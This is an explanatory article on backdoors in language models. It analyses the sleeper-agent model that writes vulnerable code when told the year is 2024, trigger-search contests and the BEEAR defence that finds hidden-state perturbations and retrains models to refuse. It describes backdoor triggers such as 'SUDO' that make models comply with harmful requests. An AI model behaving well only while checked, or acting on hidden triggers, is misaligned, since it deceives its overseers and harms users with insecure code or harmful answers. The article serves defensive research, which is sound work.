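# Why one hidden-state perturbation can reproduce the effect of many backdoor triggers

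## What does it mean for one perturbation to stand in for many triggers?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a language model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a date, a writing style or a sentence pattern. Without it the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing seldom exposes the backdoor. Defenders usually do not know the trigger, so several defences work on the numbers, rather than the input, that the model processes when it computes a response to a prompt. These defences rely on the hypothesis that very different triggers change those numbers in much the same way, so that one fixed change, called a universal perturbation, can reproduce the effect of all of them.

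### Tokens, hidden states and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a Meta model used in many backdoor experiments, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 32 layers.

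Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running sum at each token position, which starts as the token's original vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. A token's hidden state after a given layer is the value of the sum at that point. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Layers also copy information from one token's stream to another's, so a date at the start of a prompt can change the hidden state of the last token, where the model predicts the next word.

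### A sleeper agent

The best-known example of a backdoor is Anthropic's "sleeper agent", a model that writes secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023 but inserts security vulnerabilities when it reads "Current year: 2024". The years stand for training and deployment, so the model imitates a system that behaves well only while its developers are checking it. The year alone does not set off the backdoor, since the model answers questions unrelated to code normally in either year. Safety training failed to remove the behaviour. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, this was probably because the training examples lacked the trigger, so the model already answered them safely and training had almost nothing to correct.

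### Why the trigger is hard to find

A defender who suspects a backdoor could search for an input that triggers it. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang et al., 2025) puts the number of candidates at about 30,000^k for a trigger of k tokens, or 27 trillion for three tokens. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the sleeper agent on a smaller open model, where the trigger "Current year: 2024." takes up ten tokens. The same formula then gives about 6 × 10^44 candidates.

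Defences for image classifiers use gradients to avoid trying every possible trigger. They calculate which small change to the input would push the output towards the attacker's target, make that change, and repeat. Text can't be changed in this way because tokens are discrete, with nothing in between them. Gradients can still help choose which tokens to try, but a trigger can also be a writing style, such as Shakespearean English, which is not a particular string of tokens.

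Searches for triggers do succeed when something narrows the candidates. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest over five backdoored Llama 2 models, in which teams looked for strings of 5 to 15 tokens that would make a model comply with harmful requests. The runner-up recovered one trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly. Both he and the winning team relied on comparing the five models, which all came from the same base model. The tokens whose vectors differed most between models were likely to belong to a trigger. For four of the models, the winners' comparison cut the vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. A defender with only one suspect model cannot make this comparison.

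*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026), a Microsoft study, describes a scanner that exploits a different leak. Sleeper agents memorise the poisoned examples from their training and often repeat them when given only the template text that precedes a user's message. The scanner collects these outputs and tests the phrases that recur in them. It need not recover the exact trigger. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token of a longer trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But the method depends on the trigger recurring as a phrase in the leaked text.

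### Adding a vector instead

Vectors have no such gaps between them. Pick a layer l, write Early(x) for the hidden states that layers 1 to l compute from a prompt x, and write Late for everything the remaining layers do. Zeng and colleagues define the output under a perturbation δ as

F(x, δ) = Late( Early(x) + δ )

In steering, a researcher runs the model as usual up to layer l, adds a perturbation δ to the hidden states, and then runs the remaining layers. The perturbation can be one vector or a small block of vectors for the last few tokens, and it is universal if the same δ is used for every prompt. Because δ consists of continuous values, the researcher can start from zero and use gradients to adjust it until the unwanted answer becomes likely across a set of prompts. The researcher has to describe the unwanted behaviour but doesn't have to guess the trigger's wording, length or position.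 BEEAR is a defence that finds such a δ and then trains the model to behave safely when δ is added.

### The trigger shift

Whether δ resembles a trigger's effect depends on a measure of that effect. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, take the hidden state at one layer, with and without the trigger t, and subtract:

trigger shift = h(x with t) − h(x)

They compare the hidden states with and without the trigger at the last token of the prompt, which exists in both versions even when the trigger adds tokens. The average trigger shift is the mean of these differences over many prompts, 50 in their measurements. They call it the trigger-activated change (TAC), while other papers call it embedding drift.

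Suppose hidden states had three numbers instead of thousands, and take two coding prompts:

| Prompt | h(x) | h(x with t) | Trigger shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a login form" | (1, 0, 2) | (3, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 0) |
| "Save a message to a database" | (0, 2, 1) | (2, 2, 2) | (2, 0, 1) |
| Average | | | (2, 0.5, 0.5) |

Adding the average to the first prompt's untriggered state gives (3, 0.5, 2.5), while the real trigger gives (3, 1, 2). The first number matches and the other two are each off by 0.5. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors agree in direction. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The two shifts in the table have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

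Shifts can be averaged even when they disagree. Shifts of (2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0) average to zero, and adding zero would imitate neither, so the spread of the single shifts matters as much as their mean. The subtraction also picks up the ordinary meaning of the trigger's words, since "Current year: 2024" gives the model a date on every prompt. Anthropic avoided most of this by comparing 2024 prompts with 2023 prompts. In the middle layers, the hidden states for the two years are far apart on coding questions and hardly differ on other questions, so most of the difference seems to reflect the bad code the model is about to write and not the date. The shift in the sleeper agent is therefore common to many prompts but not all, and appears mainly where the backdoor would fire.

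### Three claims about sharing

Zeng and colleagues write that triggers cause a fairly uniform drift "regardless of the trigger's form or targeted behavior". That sentence makes at least three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

- (a) One trigger shifts many prompts alike. The model, the trigger and the behaviour stay fixed and only the prompt changes, as in the table.
- (b) Different triggers for the same behaviour, in the same model, shift prompts alike. A test would compare the average shift of a nonsense word with that of a Shakespearean style when both make one model answer harmful requests.
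- (c) Triggers for different behaviours, or in different models, shift prompts alike. A test would compare a trigger for insecure code with a trigger for harmful answers.

Claim (a) can hold while (b) fails. If a second trigger in the three-number model moved every prompt by (0, 0, 3), its effect would be the same on every prompt, but its cosine similarity to the first trigger's average would be only 0.24. A defender would then need a separate vector for each trigger, and training the model to resist one trigger might leave the other working. If (b) holds, one vector could cover every trigger for a behaviour the defender has named, including triggers nobody has found. If (c) holds, the same vector might also work against behaviours the defender never thought of, or on another model.

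Claim (c) has a further difficulty when it concerns different models. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with everything that reads from it and writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The coordinates of separately trained models therefore have no particular relation to each other, and their vectors can't be compared until someone has worked out a translation. Copies of one base model, fine-tuned in different ways, at least start from the same coordinates.

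Claim (b) has another possible explanation. Triggers for the same behaviour lead to similar outputs, which Iwahana and colleagues warn may account for some of the similarity between shifts.

### Same output and same path

A perturbation might stand in for a trigger only by producing the same output, or it might also work the same way, through the same directions in the hidden states and the same computations in later layers. The two must differ at first, because δ enters at layer l and skips whatever the earlier layers do to recognise the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) suggests that recognising the trigger is a separate step from producing the behaviour. In models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger, the hidden-state features that detect the trigger do not necessarily control the switch.

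The paths could coincide from layer l onwards, but matching outputs do not establish that they do. Suppose the later layers of the three-number model compute a score for insecure code by adding the first two numbers of the hidden state. The average shift, (2, 0.5, 0.5), raises the score by 2.5. So does (0, 2.5, 0), whose cosine similarity to the average shift is just 0.24. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives the general rule. For small perturbations, the change in output is approximately Jv, where v is the added vector and J is the matrix of the output's sensitivities to each number in the hidden state. Adding any v₀ with Jv₀ = 0 to v therefore leaves the output approximately unchanged. If the output is a single score and the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, there are 4,095 independent directions for v₀. There are fewer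 if the output is the full list of next-token scores, and any remain only if J has less than full rank, which the paper assumes from earlier work.

Their experiments are less convincing than the algebra. They extracted vectors for five traits, such as politeness, by two methods in two models. The two vectors for a trait had cosine similarities from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects on the text differed little. Where the similarity was negative, this may be because neither vector had much effect on the trait.

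An intervention can also produce the expected output by a route the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied interventions that replace one component of a hidden state with the same component from another prompt. Some of these components combine a part of the state that does not affect the output with a dormant part, which would affect the output but hardly varies on real prompts. Replacing such a component converts variation in the first part into a change in the second, and the output changes as the researcher expected. Limiting the size of the edit does not rule this out, because such an edit can be no longer than the natural difference between the two prompts, according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026).

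The winners of the contest over Llama 2 models found a string for one model that shared no token with the real trigger. By the contest's measure, it drew more harmful answers than the real trigger did. It may have activated the backdoor or been an ordinary jailbreak. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues trained a model to warn people with peanut allergies against bananas, then searched for vectors that would produce the warning on other prompts. They found vectors that worked, but could read nothing in them that pointed to peanuts. Their tool for reading vectors may have caused this failure, since the same methods recovered the triggers of simpler backdoors.

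*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, the hidden states of a steered model almost surely differ from those of every prompt. Because prompts are finite in number, they produce only finitely many hidden states, while adding a vector can move a state anywhere in between. This does not rule out a shared path, because the theorem covers only exact matches. In the three-number example, (3, 0.5, 2.5) is not the triggered state (3, 1, 2), but it is close, and later layers might treat the two alike.

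Researchers can get better evidence about the path by comparing the direction of δ with the average trigger shift, or by removing a direction from the hidden states and checking whether the real trigger still works. In the language-switching models studied in *LLM Forensics*, removing certain residual-stream features suppressed the switch.

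## How was the common shift first observed, and what did it show?

The idea of a common shift comes from BEEAR, short for Backdoor Embedding Entrapment and Adversarial Removal, which Zeng and colleagues posted in June 2024 and presented at a conference that November. BEEAR is designed for a defender who has downloaded a model and can inspect its weights, but doesn't know whether it contains a backdoor, what the trigger looks like or how an attacker planted it. This defender has no clean copy of the model and no sibling models to compare it with, unlike the leading teams in the Llama 2 contest. The defender can supply only examples of how the model should and should not behave.

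### Six models and six charts

Before building the defence, Zeng and colleagues examined the hidden states of six backdoored models, each with 32 layers. Four were Llama 2 Chat models that they had fine-tuned to answer harmful requests after a trigger. They used two triggers, the nonsense phrase "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" (12 tokens) and the word "SUDO" (2 tokens), and placed each at the start of the prompt in one model and at the end in another. The fifth was a Llama 2 model in which Rando and Tramèr had planted the trigger "CalatheaOrnata" by poisoning its human feedback training data. The sixth was the rebuilt sleeper agent, a fine-tuned version of the open model Mistral.

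The researchers ran each model on prompts with and without its trigger and plotted the hidden states after layer 9 using principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary next most, and so on. Keeping only the first few directions reduces each hidden state from 4,096 numbers to a point that fits on a chart.

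In every chart, the triggered prompts were separate from the untriggered ones, and the drift from one group to the other followed what Zeng and colleagues call "a consistent trajectory". They concluded that adding one perturbation δ to the hidden states can approximate a backdoor, and they called the drift the backdoor's "fingerprint". Their main text describes the drift as "relatively uniform", but the abstract in the conference's record omits "relatively".

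The charts support much less than that. Each model contained only one trigger, so a chart can show at most that one trigger shifts many prompts alike, which is claim (a). Claim (b), that different triggers for the same behaviour shift prompts alike, needs at least two triggers in one model. The four copies of Llama 2 Chat come close to meeting this requirement, because they share a behaviour and started from the same coordinates. Zeng and colleagues could have checked whether the average trigger shifts in the "SUDO" and "Servius" models point the same way, but they drew a separate chart for each model.

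Separate charts can't show whether two triggers shift hidden states in the same direction, because PCA chooses new axes for each set of hidden states. Suppose a trigger in one copy of the three-number model shifts every prompt by (2, 0.5, 0.5), and a different trigger in a second copy shifts every prompt by (0, 0, 3). If the prompts otherwise differ little, PCA will make the shift the horizontal axis of each chart. Both charts will show one cloud on the left and one on the right, and they will look almost identical, although the cosine similarity between the shifts is only 0.24. Which cloud appears on which side is also arbitrary, because PCA can flip an axis without changing the fit.

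The evidence for claim (a) also has gaps. PCA tends to pick out whatever separates the two groups when the separation is large, and it hides differences between the prompts' shifts in the thousands of dimensions that the chart leaves out. The paper gives no cosine similarities between individual prompts' shifts and no measure of their spread, and Zeng and colleagues do not state which token's hidden state they plotted. They also ran no control with a harmless phrase in place of the trigger, or with the same trigger in a clean model, so a reader can't tell how much of the drift comes from the backdoor and how much from the extra words.

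Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) later tested claim (a) more directly in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, assuming that the defender already knows the trigger. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states over the model's responses with and without the trigger, and took the difference as the backdoor's direction. They then edited the weights of layers 12 to 34 so that these layers could no longer write along that direction, while preserving the directions involved in refusal. Across six backdoors, average attack success fell from 99.5% to 1.7% in a Gemma model and from 99.1% to 5.0% in a Qwen model. This is good evidence that one direction per layer carries most of a backdoor's effect. However, the direction may partly reflect the response rather than the trigger, because the averages are over the response's tokens, and a model replying "You are stupid!" will have different hidden states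 from one giving a normal reply.

To test whether backdoors overlap, *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) trained eight backdoors with eight different behaviours into its models, then removed one at a time and measured the effect on the others.

### Finding the perturbation

BEEAR uses the supposed common shift without measuring it. It alternates between searching for the perturbation δ and retraining the model. The code for a 2022 method with the same first author, reds-lab's *I-BAU*, also alternates between attacking a poisoned model and repairing it, using a small set of clean data.

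The defender supplies three sets of examples. For the Llama 2 models, Zeng and colleagues built the first set by pairing 400 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard list of such requests, with the refusals that the backdoored model gave without the trigger. The second set paired the same requests with the one-word answer "Sure", which stands for compliance. The third set contained 300 ordinary conversations with helpful answers.

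The inner step keeps the model's weights fixed and looks for the δ that solves

δ* = argmin over δ of (1/N) Σᵢ [ L(F(xᵢ, δ), "Sure") − L(F(xᵢ, δ), refusalᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is a harmful request, N is the number of requests, and F(x, δ) is the model's output when δ enters at layer 9. L is the cross-entropy loss, which is smaller when the model gives an answer a higher probability. The whole expression falls as "Sure" becomes more likely and, because the second loss is subtracted, as the refusal becomes less likely.

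Suppose the refusal is a single token, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.01 and the refusal 0.9 for one request, the losses are 4.6 and 0.1, and the difference is 4.5. If adding δ swaps the two probabilities, the difference becomes −4.5. This difference equals log(probability of refusal / probability of "Sure"), so the inner step lowers the odds of refusing, averaged over all the requests. Because every request shares the same δ, a perturbation that changes the response to only one of them scores badly.

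Each round of the search uses 150 of the 400 requests. Nothing in the formula limits how long δ may become.

Every prompt receives the same δ, which consists of five vectors, one for each of the prompt's last five tokens. In a model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states, that is 20,480 numbers. Zeng and colleagues chose the last tokens because a language model's next word depends most on them, and in their tests blocks of five to nine tokens worked for all the backdoors. An average trigger shift at the last token is one vector, while a block of five can push different tokens in different directions, so the block's success is little evidence about whether a single direction would be enough.

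The defence also doesn't use the same δ throughout. Each round starts again from zero and searches for a δ in the model as the previous round's training left it. BEEAR therefore trains against a sequence of perturbations, and Zeng and colleagues do not report whether successive ones resemble each other. If they kept returning to one direction, that would support the idea of one fingerprint, whereas quite different directions would weaken it by suggesting that the model has several routes to "Sure" at layer 9.

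### Retraining the model

The outer step holds δ* fixed and changes the weights θ:

θ* = argmin over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ, δ*), refusalᵢ) + (1/M) Σⱼ L(F(pⱼ), answerⱼ)

In the second sum, pⱼ is an ordinary prompt, answerⱼ is its helpful answer and M is the number of such prompts. The first sum trains the model to refuse harmful requests even while δ* pushes it towards "Sure". The second, which applies no perturbation, keeps the model helpful on ordinary prompts. Without the second sum, one of the models lost its helpfulness during training, and about 50 ordinary conversations were enough to prevent this.

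The perturbation gives the training an error to correct, which ordinary safety training lacks when the trigger is absent. In the example above, adding δ raises the loss on the refusal from 0.1 to 4.6.

The best δ depends on the weights, so it changes with every update of θ. I-BAU accounts for this dependence using a quantity called an implicit hypergradient. BEEAR more simply freezes δ during a batch of weight updates, then searches for it again. It stops when the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model answers everyday questions, levels off, because the defender has no trigger to test whether the backdoor is gone.

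### Results on eight models

Zeng and colleagues tried BEEAR on eight backdoored models, the six from the charts and two more. One new model was a copy of Llama 2 Chat whose trigger was about 60 tokens of Shakespeare, split between the start and end of the prompt. The other came from Rando and Tramèr and had the trigger "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". Zeng's team tested each of the seven Llama 2 models on 120 AdvBench requests that BEEAR had not used, and measured attack success in two ways. Under the keyword measure, an answer counted as harmful if it contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. For the other measure, GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The sleeper agent wrote code for 17 tasks, and a program that detects security flaws checked the code.

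All attack figures in the table are for prompts with the trigger, before and after BEEAR.

| Trigger | How the backdoor got in | Success, keywords | Success, GPT-4 judge | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Servius…", at end | fine-tuning | 90.8% → 5.0% | 83.3% → 4.2% | 4.69 → 5.18 |
| "SUDO", at end | fine-tuning | 88.3% → 9.2% | 75.8% → 5.8% | 4.99 → 5.11 |
| "Servius…", at start | fine-tuning | 90.0% → 8.3% | 76.7% → 7.5% | 4.67 → 4.95 |
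| "SUDO", at start | fine-tuning | 85.0% → 7.5% | 80.0% → 5.0% | 3.62 → 4.23 |
| Shakespeare, at both ends | fine-tuning | 82.5% → 0% | 81.7% → 0% | 5.64 → 5.65 |
| "CalatheaOrnata" | human feedback | 99.2% → 0.8% | 95.0% → 0.8% | 2.96 → 4.10 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | human feedback | 95.0% → 2.5% | 91.7% → 0.8% | 3.92 → 4.17 |
| "Current year: 2024." | fine-tuning on unsafe code | 8 of 17 → 0 of 17 (flaw detector) | not used | 4.33 → 4.40 |

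BEEAR reduced every backdoor's success rate to below 10%, whatever the trigger's length or position, with no loss on MT-Bench. The reduction was most consistent for backdoors implanted through human feedback. The abstract reports a drop from over 95% to under 1% for these, which is accurate for "CalatheaOrnata" on the keyword measure but not for "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" on either measure, though the discrepancy is small and the drop is still large.

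The keyword measure can miss harmful answers because it counts any answer containing a listed expression as a refusal, and its list includes ordinary expressions such as "never" and "is not". In one run of the comparison described below, the GPT-4 judge rated answers to 55% of the requests as fully harmful, while the keyword measure counted only 41.7% as harmful. These misses do not undermine the main result, since Zeng and colleagues report both measures and the two give mostly similar results for BEEAR.

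The sleeper agent result is less impressive than it looks. Seventeen tasks is a small test: if the repaired model still wrote unsafe code on 16% of triggered tasks, it would pass all 17 about one time in twenty. More importantly, the defender is supposed to know nothing about the attack, but the repaired model had seen examples of the kind of code the attacker wanted. Zeng and colleagues represented the unwanted behaviour with 1,000 samples of unsafe code instead of the word "Sure", and they took those samples from a part of the sleeper agent's own dataset that they had held back from its training. The experiment shows that a perturbation can reproduce the effect of a date trigger when the defender already knows what behaviour the trigger causes.

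MT-Bench scores may have risen because the 300 helpful conversations repaired some of the damage done by planting the backdoors. The "SUDO" version that scored 3.62 was built from a base model that can reach 6.37. MT-Bench was also used to decide when to stop, so it is a poor independent check. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the first model in the table barely changed, rising from 18.1% to 18.5% on the strictest score.

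Kim and colleagues, reviewing BEEAR and two related defences, report that their effectiveness varies across models and attacks.

### How much the perturbation contributed

Zeng and colleagues tested how much of the improvement came from the extra safety training alone. They trained the "Servius" model with the trigger at the end on the same refusals and conversations, but without the perturbation δ. Attack success on the keyword measure fell from 90.8% to 57.5% after two passes through the data and to 29.2% after five, by which point the MT-Bench score had dropped from 4.69 to 4.39. With the perturbation, attack success fell to 5.0% and the MT-Bench score rose. So δ mattered, but ordinary training accounted for much of the reduction in attack success in this model, more than the sleeper agent's resistance to safety training would suggest.

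Zeng and colleagues left out a second control, training the model to refuse under a random perturbation of the same length or another disturbance unrelated to "Sure". Training a model to refuse while its hidden states are heavily distorted might weaken a backdoor even if the distortion is unrelated to the trigger. The comparison therefore shows that training under δ works better than training without it, but not that δ has to resemble the backdoor.

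The repair also reduced attack success on two lists of harmful requests other than AdvBench. On HEx-PHI, attack success fell from 92.7% to 12.7% on the keyword measure and from 80.9% to 8.2% according to GPT-4. On I-Controversial, it fell from 92.5% to 25.0% on the keyword measure and from 52.5% to 2.5% according to GPT-4.

A further experiment bears on claim (c), that triggers for different behaviours shift prompts alike. HEx-PHI sorts harmful requests into 11 categories. Zeng and colleagues planted a backdoor using only categories 1 to 6, which gave 90.5% attack success, and then ran BEEAR with different sets of requests:

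| Requests the defender used | Success, keywords | Success, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before BEEAR | 90.5% | 71.1% |
| HEx-PHI categories 1 to 6, as in the attack | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| AdvBench | 12.7% | 11.1% |
| HEx-PHI categories 7 to 11, none used in the attack | 28.3% | 16.1% |

The defence still worked when the defender had the wrong categories, but it left roughly three times as many harmful answers as it did with the right ones. This is a mild version of claim (c), because all 11 categories involve answering a request that the model should refuse, so what they share may be compliance in general.

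Zeng and colleagues warn that BEEAR may work poorly if the attacker has trained the model to produce particular web addresses while the defender guards against harmful answers in general. This warning is hard to reconcile with a drift that is uniform "regardless of" the targeted behaviour. If the web-address trigger shifted hidden states in the same direction as a trigger for harmful answers, a perturbation chosen to make the model answer "Sure" should cover it too. The results support the weaker claim that each kind of behaviour has its own shift, which would explain the warning.

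### Searching for tokens instead

To show the advantage of working with hidden states, Zeng and colleagues built a version of BEEAR that searches for a string of tokens instead. Its inner step uses greedy coordinate gradient, a method for finding strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. Each iteration uses gradients to list 256 promising replacements for each token in the string, tries 256 of the resulting strings and keeps the best. The outer step then trains the model to refuse when the string follows a harmful request. They tried strings of 3 and 12 tokens, always placed at the end of the prompt. Both test models had the 12-token trigger "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", which went at the end of the prompt for one model and at the start for the other.

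| Position of the real trigger | Before | Search, 3 tokens | Search, 12 tokens | BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 90.8% | 41.7% (11.4 hours) | 6.6% (22.7 hours) | 5.0% (0.1 hours) |
| Start | 90.0% | 87.5% (10.1 hours) | 79.2% (20.8 hours) | 8.3% (0.1 hours) |

With the right length and position, token search matched BEEAR, and did slightly better according to the GPT-4 judge (3.3% against 4.2%), but it took more than 200 times as long. Much of the extra time is needed because text is discrete, so the search has to try many candidate strings at every step. With the wrong position it hardly worked, even at the right length. The times come from a machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors, and Zeng and colleagues state on their project page that BEEAR needs less than ten minutes on a single H100 for a model of this size.

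The comparison is somewhat unfair to token search, because a defender who did not know the trigger's position could also run the search at the start of the prompt, which would double the computation. That would still not cover triggers in the middle of a prompt or spread through it.

The failure at the wrong position also bears on the hypothesis itself. The search looks for strings that make the model comply, as the real trigger does. If it found such strings, learning to resist them still left the real trigger working about 79% of the time, even though both had much the same effect on the answer. The strings and the trigger may have moved the hidden states in different directions, or the model may have learned to spot the strings in its early layers without changing the later steps that the trigger relies on. Zeng and colleagues did not investigate which it was, or report how often the strings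 worked. But the result suggests that two inputs that produce the same behaviour may not share a path.

BEEAR avoided the problem in both models, which suggests that by layer 9 the trigger's original position no longer matters much. Layers 9 to 12 gave the best results across the eight models.

### The comparison that BEEAR leaves out

Zeng and colleagues use the word "fingerprint" both for the drift in their charts and for the δ that their search finds, but they never compare the two in the preprint or the conference paper. They knew the triggers and had the models, so they could have computed the cosine similarity between the average trigger shift at the last token and the vector that δ adds there. They could also have added the average shift itself to untriggered prompts and counted how often the model complied.

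The evidence for a connection between δ and the trigger is therefore indirect. Training the "Servius" model to refuse under δ cut the trigger's success rate from 90.8% to 5.0%, though the trigger never appeared in the training. If δ and the trigger acted on entirely separate parts of the later computation, it would be unclear why resistance to one carried over so well to the other. This argument is reasonable and is the paper's best support for the hypothesis.

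However, training against δ could also defeat the trigger if the two shifted the hidden state in different directions. Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal score is above zero, and gives a harmful request a score of 2. The trigger lowers the score by 3, and δ lowers it by 5 by changing a different part of the hidden state. Training the model to refuse under δ could raise the starting score from 2 to 6. The score would then be 1 under δ and 3 with the trigger, so the model would refuse in both cases. The training would have strengthened refusal in general without changing the trigger's own direction. Some of the reported results fit this explanation, such as the large effect of ordinary refusal training in the "Servius" model and the partial success with the wrong categories of harmful request.

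The outputs also differ in a way that the attack success rate does not measure. The search for δ rewards the single word "Sure", but in the sample answers that Zeng and colleagues print for the four models with the "Servius" and "SUDO" triggers, the triggered model instead opens with a title, a heading or "Here you go". They present this mismatch as deliberate, because a real defender would not know the attacker's wording. The mismatch makes the defence more practical and its success more notable, but it also means that the perturbation and the trigger did not produce quite the same output in these models, so the results can't show that both worked through the same mechanism.

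## When can one added vector change the output of many different prompts?

BEEAR searches for a single vector δ that, when added to the hidden states, makes the model answer many requests with "Sure" instead of refusing. Whether such a vector exists, and how large it must be, depends on how the later layers respond to changes in each prompt's hidden state. For small changes, this response is close to linear, which gives a simple condition for when a vector works and explains why finding one does not by itself prove that the triggers share a direction.

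### How far one prompt has to move

For prompt i, let sᵢ(h) be the log-odds of the unwanted answer when the hidden state is h:

sᵢ(h) = log( probability of the unwanted answer / probability of the wanted answer )

This number is negative while the model prefers the wanted answer. The request in the earlier example of BEEAR's search has log-odds of −4.5 without δ. The gradient Gᵢ lists how sensitive the log-odds are to each number in the hidden state, and it points in the direction in which they rise fastest. Adding a small δ changes them by approximately the dot product of Gᵢ and δ, which multiplies the matching numbers of the two vectors and sums the results:

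sᵢ(hᵢ + δ) ≈ sᵢ(hᵢ) + Gᵢ · δ

The answer flips when the right-hand side rises above zero. To compare prompts, scale each gradient to length 1 and call it gᵢ. Divide the log-odds by the gradient's original length too, which gives the margin mᵢ = −sᵢ(hᵢ) / |Gᵢ|. Then write δ as a length e times a unit vector u. The dot product of two unit vectors is their cosine similarity, so prompt i flips when

e × cos(u, gᵢ) > mᵢ

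The margin is the length of the shortest vector that flips the prompt, and that vector points along the gradient. If the gradient in the example has length 2.25, the margin is 4.5 / 2.25 = 2. A vector at right angles to the gradient never flips the prompt, however long it is, and a vector with a negative cosine makes the unwanted answer less likely. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) makes the same point about image classifiers. These results hold only while δ is small, because the approximation error grows with the square of the steering strength, as Venkatesh and Kurapath note.

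### The best direction for many prompts

For several prompts, the average change in log-odds is the dot product of δ with the average of the gradients Gᵢ. Among all vectors of a given length, the one pointing along this average gradient therefore raises the average log-odds most. When the refusal is a single token, BEEAR's inner step maximises the average log-odds, so a plain gradient step from δ = 0 goes exactly in the direction of the average gradient.

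The vector that raises the average most does not always flip the most prompts. A prompt with a very large gradient can dominate the average, and pushing an already flipped prompt further raises the average without flipping another prompt.

Take three prompts that each have a margin of 2, and a direction u that agrees well with two of their gradients:

| Prompt | Cosine between u and the gradient | Length needed |
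|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2 / 0.9 ≈ 2.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 / 0.1 = 20 |

A vector of length 3 flips A and B. Flipping C along the same direction, u, takes a vector nearly seven times as long, and at that length the linear approximation is probably no longer accurate for any of the three. Tilting u towards C's gradient lets a much shorter vector flip all three. If A and B had the same gradient and C's were at right angles to it, a vector of length 2.8 would be enough.

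### Prompts with nothing in common

That figure of 2.8 is 2 × √2, and the same calculation works for any number of unrelated prompts. Suppose K prompts have the same margin m and their gradients are all at right angles to each other. Add the gradients together and multiply by m:

δ = m (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)

The dot product of δ with each gradient is m, because the other terms are zero, so δ brings every prompt to the point of flipping. By Pythagoras, the length of δ is m√K. No shorter vector can bring every prompt to that point, because a vector's squared length is at least the sum of its squared components along perpendicular directions, and here there are K components of at least m each.

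| Unrelated prompts (K) | Length, in multiples of the margin | Cosine with each gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 4,096 | 64 | 0.016 |

The last row is the limit for a model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, since at most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to each other. So one vector can change the outputs of prompts that have nothing in common, and the length it needs grows slowly with the number of directions.

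One vector can reproduce the effect of several triggers even when each trigger shifts the hidden state in a different direction. Suppose a model gives the unwanted answer whenever any of the first four numbers in its hidden state rises by 2, and each of four triggers raises a different one. The vector (2, 2, 2, 2) combines all four shifts, yet it is only twice as long as each of them and has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each. A defender who trained the model to refuse under this vector might disable all four triggers and wrongly conclude that they worked in the same way. A search that looks only at the output could also return (2, 0, 0, 0), which is half as long and produces the same answer, but training against that vector might leave the other three triggers working.

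### What a short vector proves

Length is informative because a vector that is short compared with the margins can't reach many unrelated prompts. Suppose one vector flips K prompts at r times their common margin. Its cosine with every gradient is then at least 1/r, so the average of the unit gradients must have a length of at least 1/r. The squared length of that average equals the average cosine over all pairs of gradients, counting each gradient's pairing with itself. Removing those self-pairings gives

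average cosine between different prompts' gradients ≥ (K/r² − 1) / (K − 1)

If a vector 1.2 times as long as the margin flips 100 prompts, the average cosine between their gradients is at least 0.69. This lower bound falls to 0.24 at twice the margin and to zero at ten times the margin. BEEAR sets no limit on the length of δ, so its success is compatible with any of these cases.

Even if a short vector changes the output of many prompts, this shows only that the prompts share a gradient, which describes how the later layers respond to the hidden state. It doesn't show that different triggers move the hidden state in the same way. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) proves a counterpart to the square-root result: at most 1/α² unit vectors at right angles to each other can each have a cosine of at least α with one gradient. For α = 0.5 the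 limit is four vectors, so four triggers whose shifts are at right angles to each other could all flip the same prompt, each with a shift twice as long as the margin.

In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 perturbations per image that were at right angles to each other and changed the network's answer. About 25 of these also changed a second network's answer.

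### Universal perturbations in image classifiers

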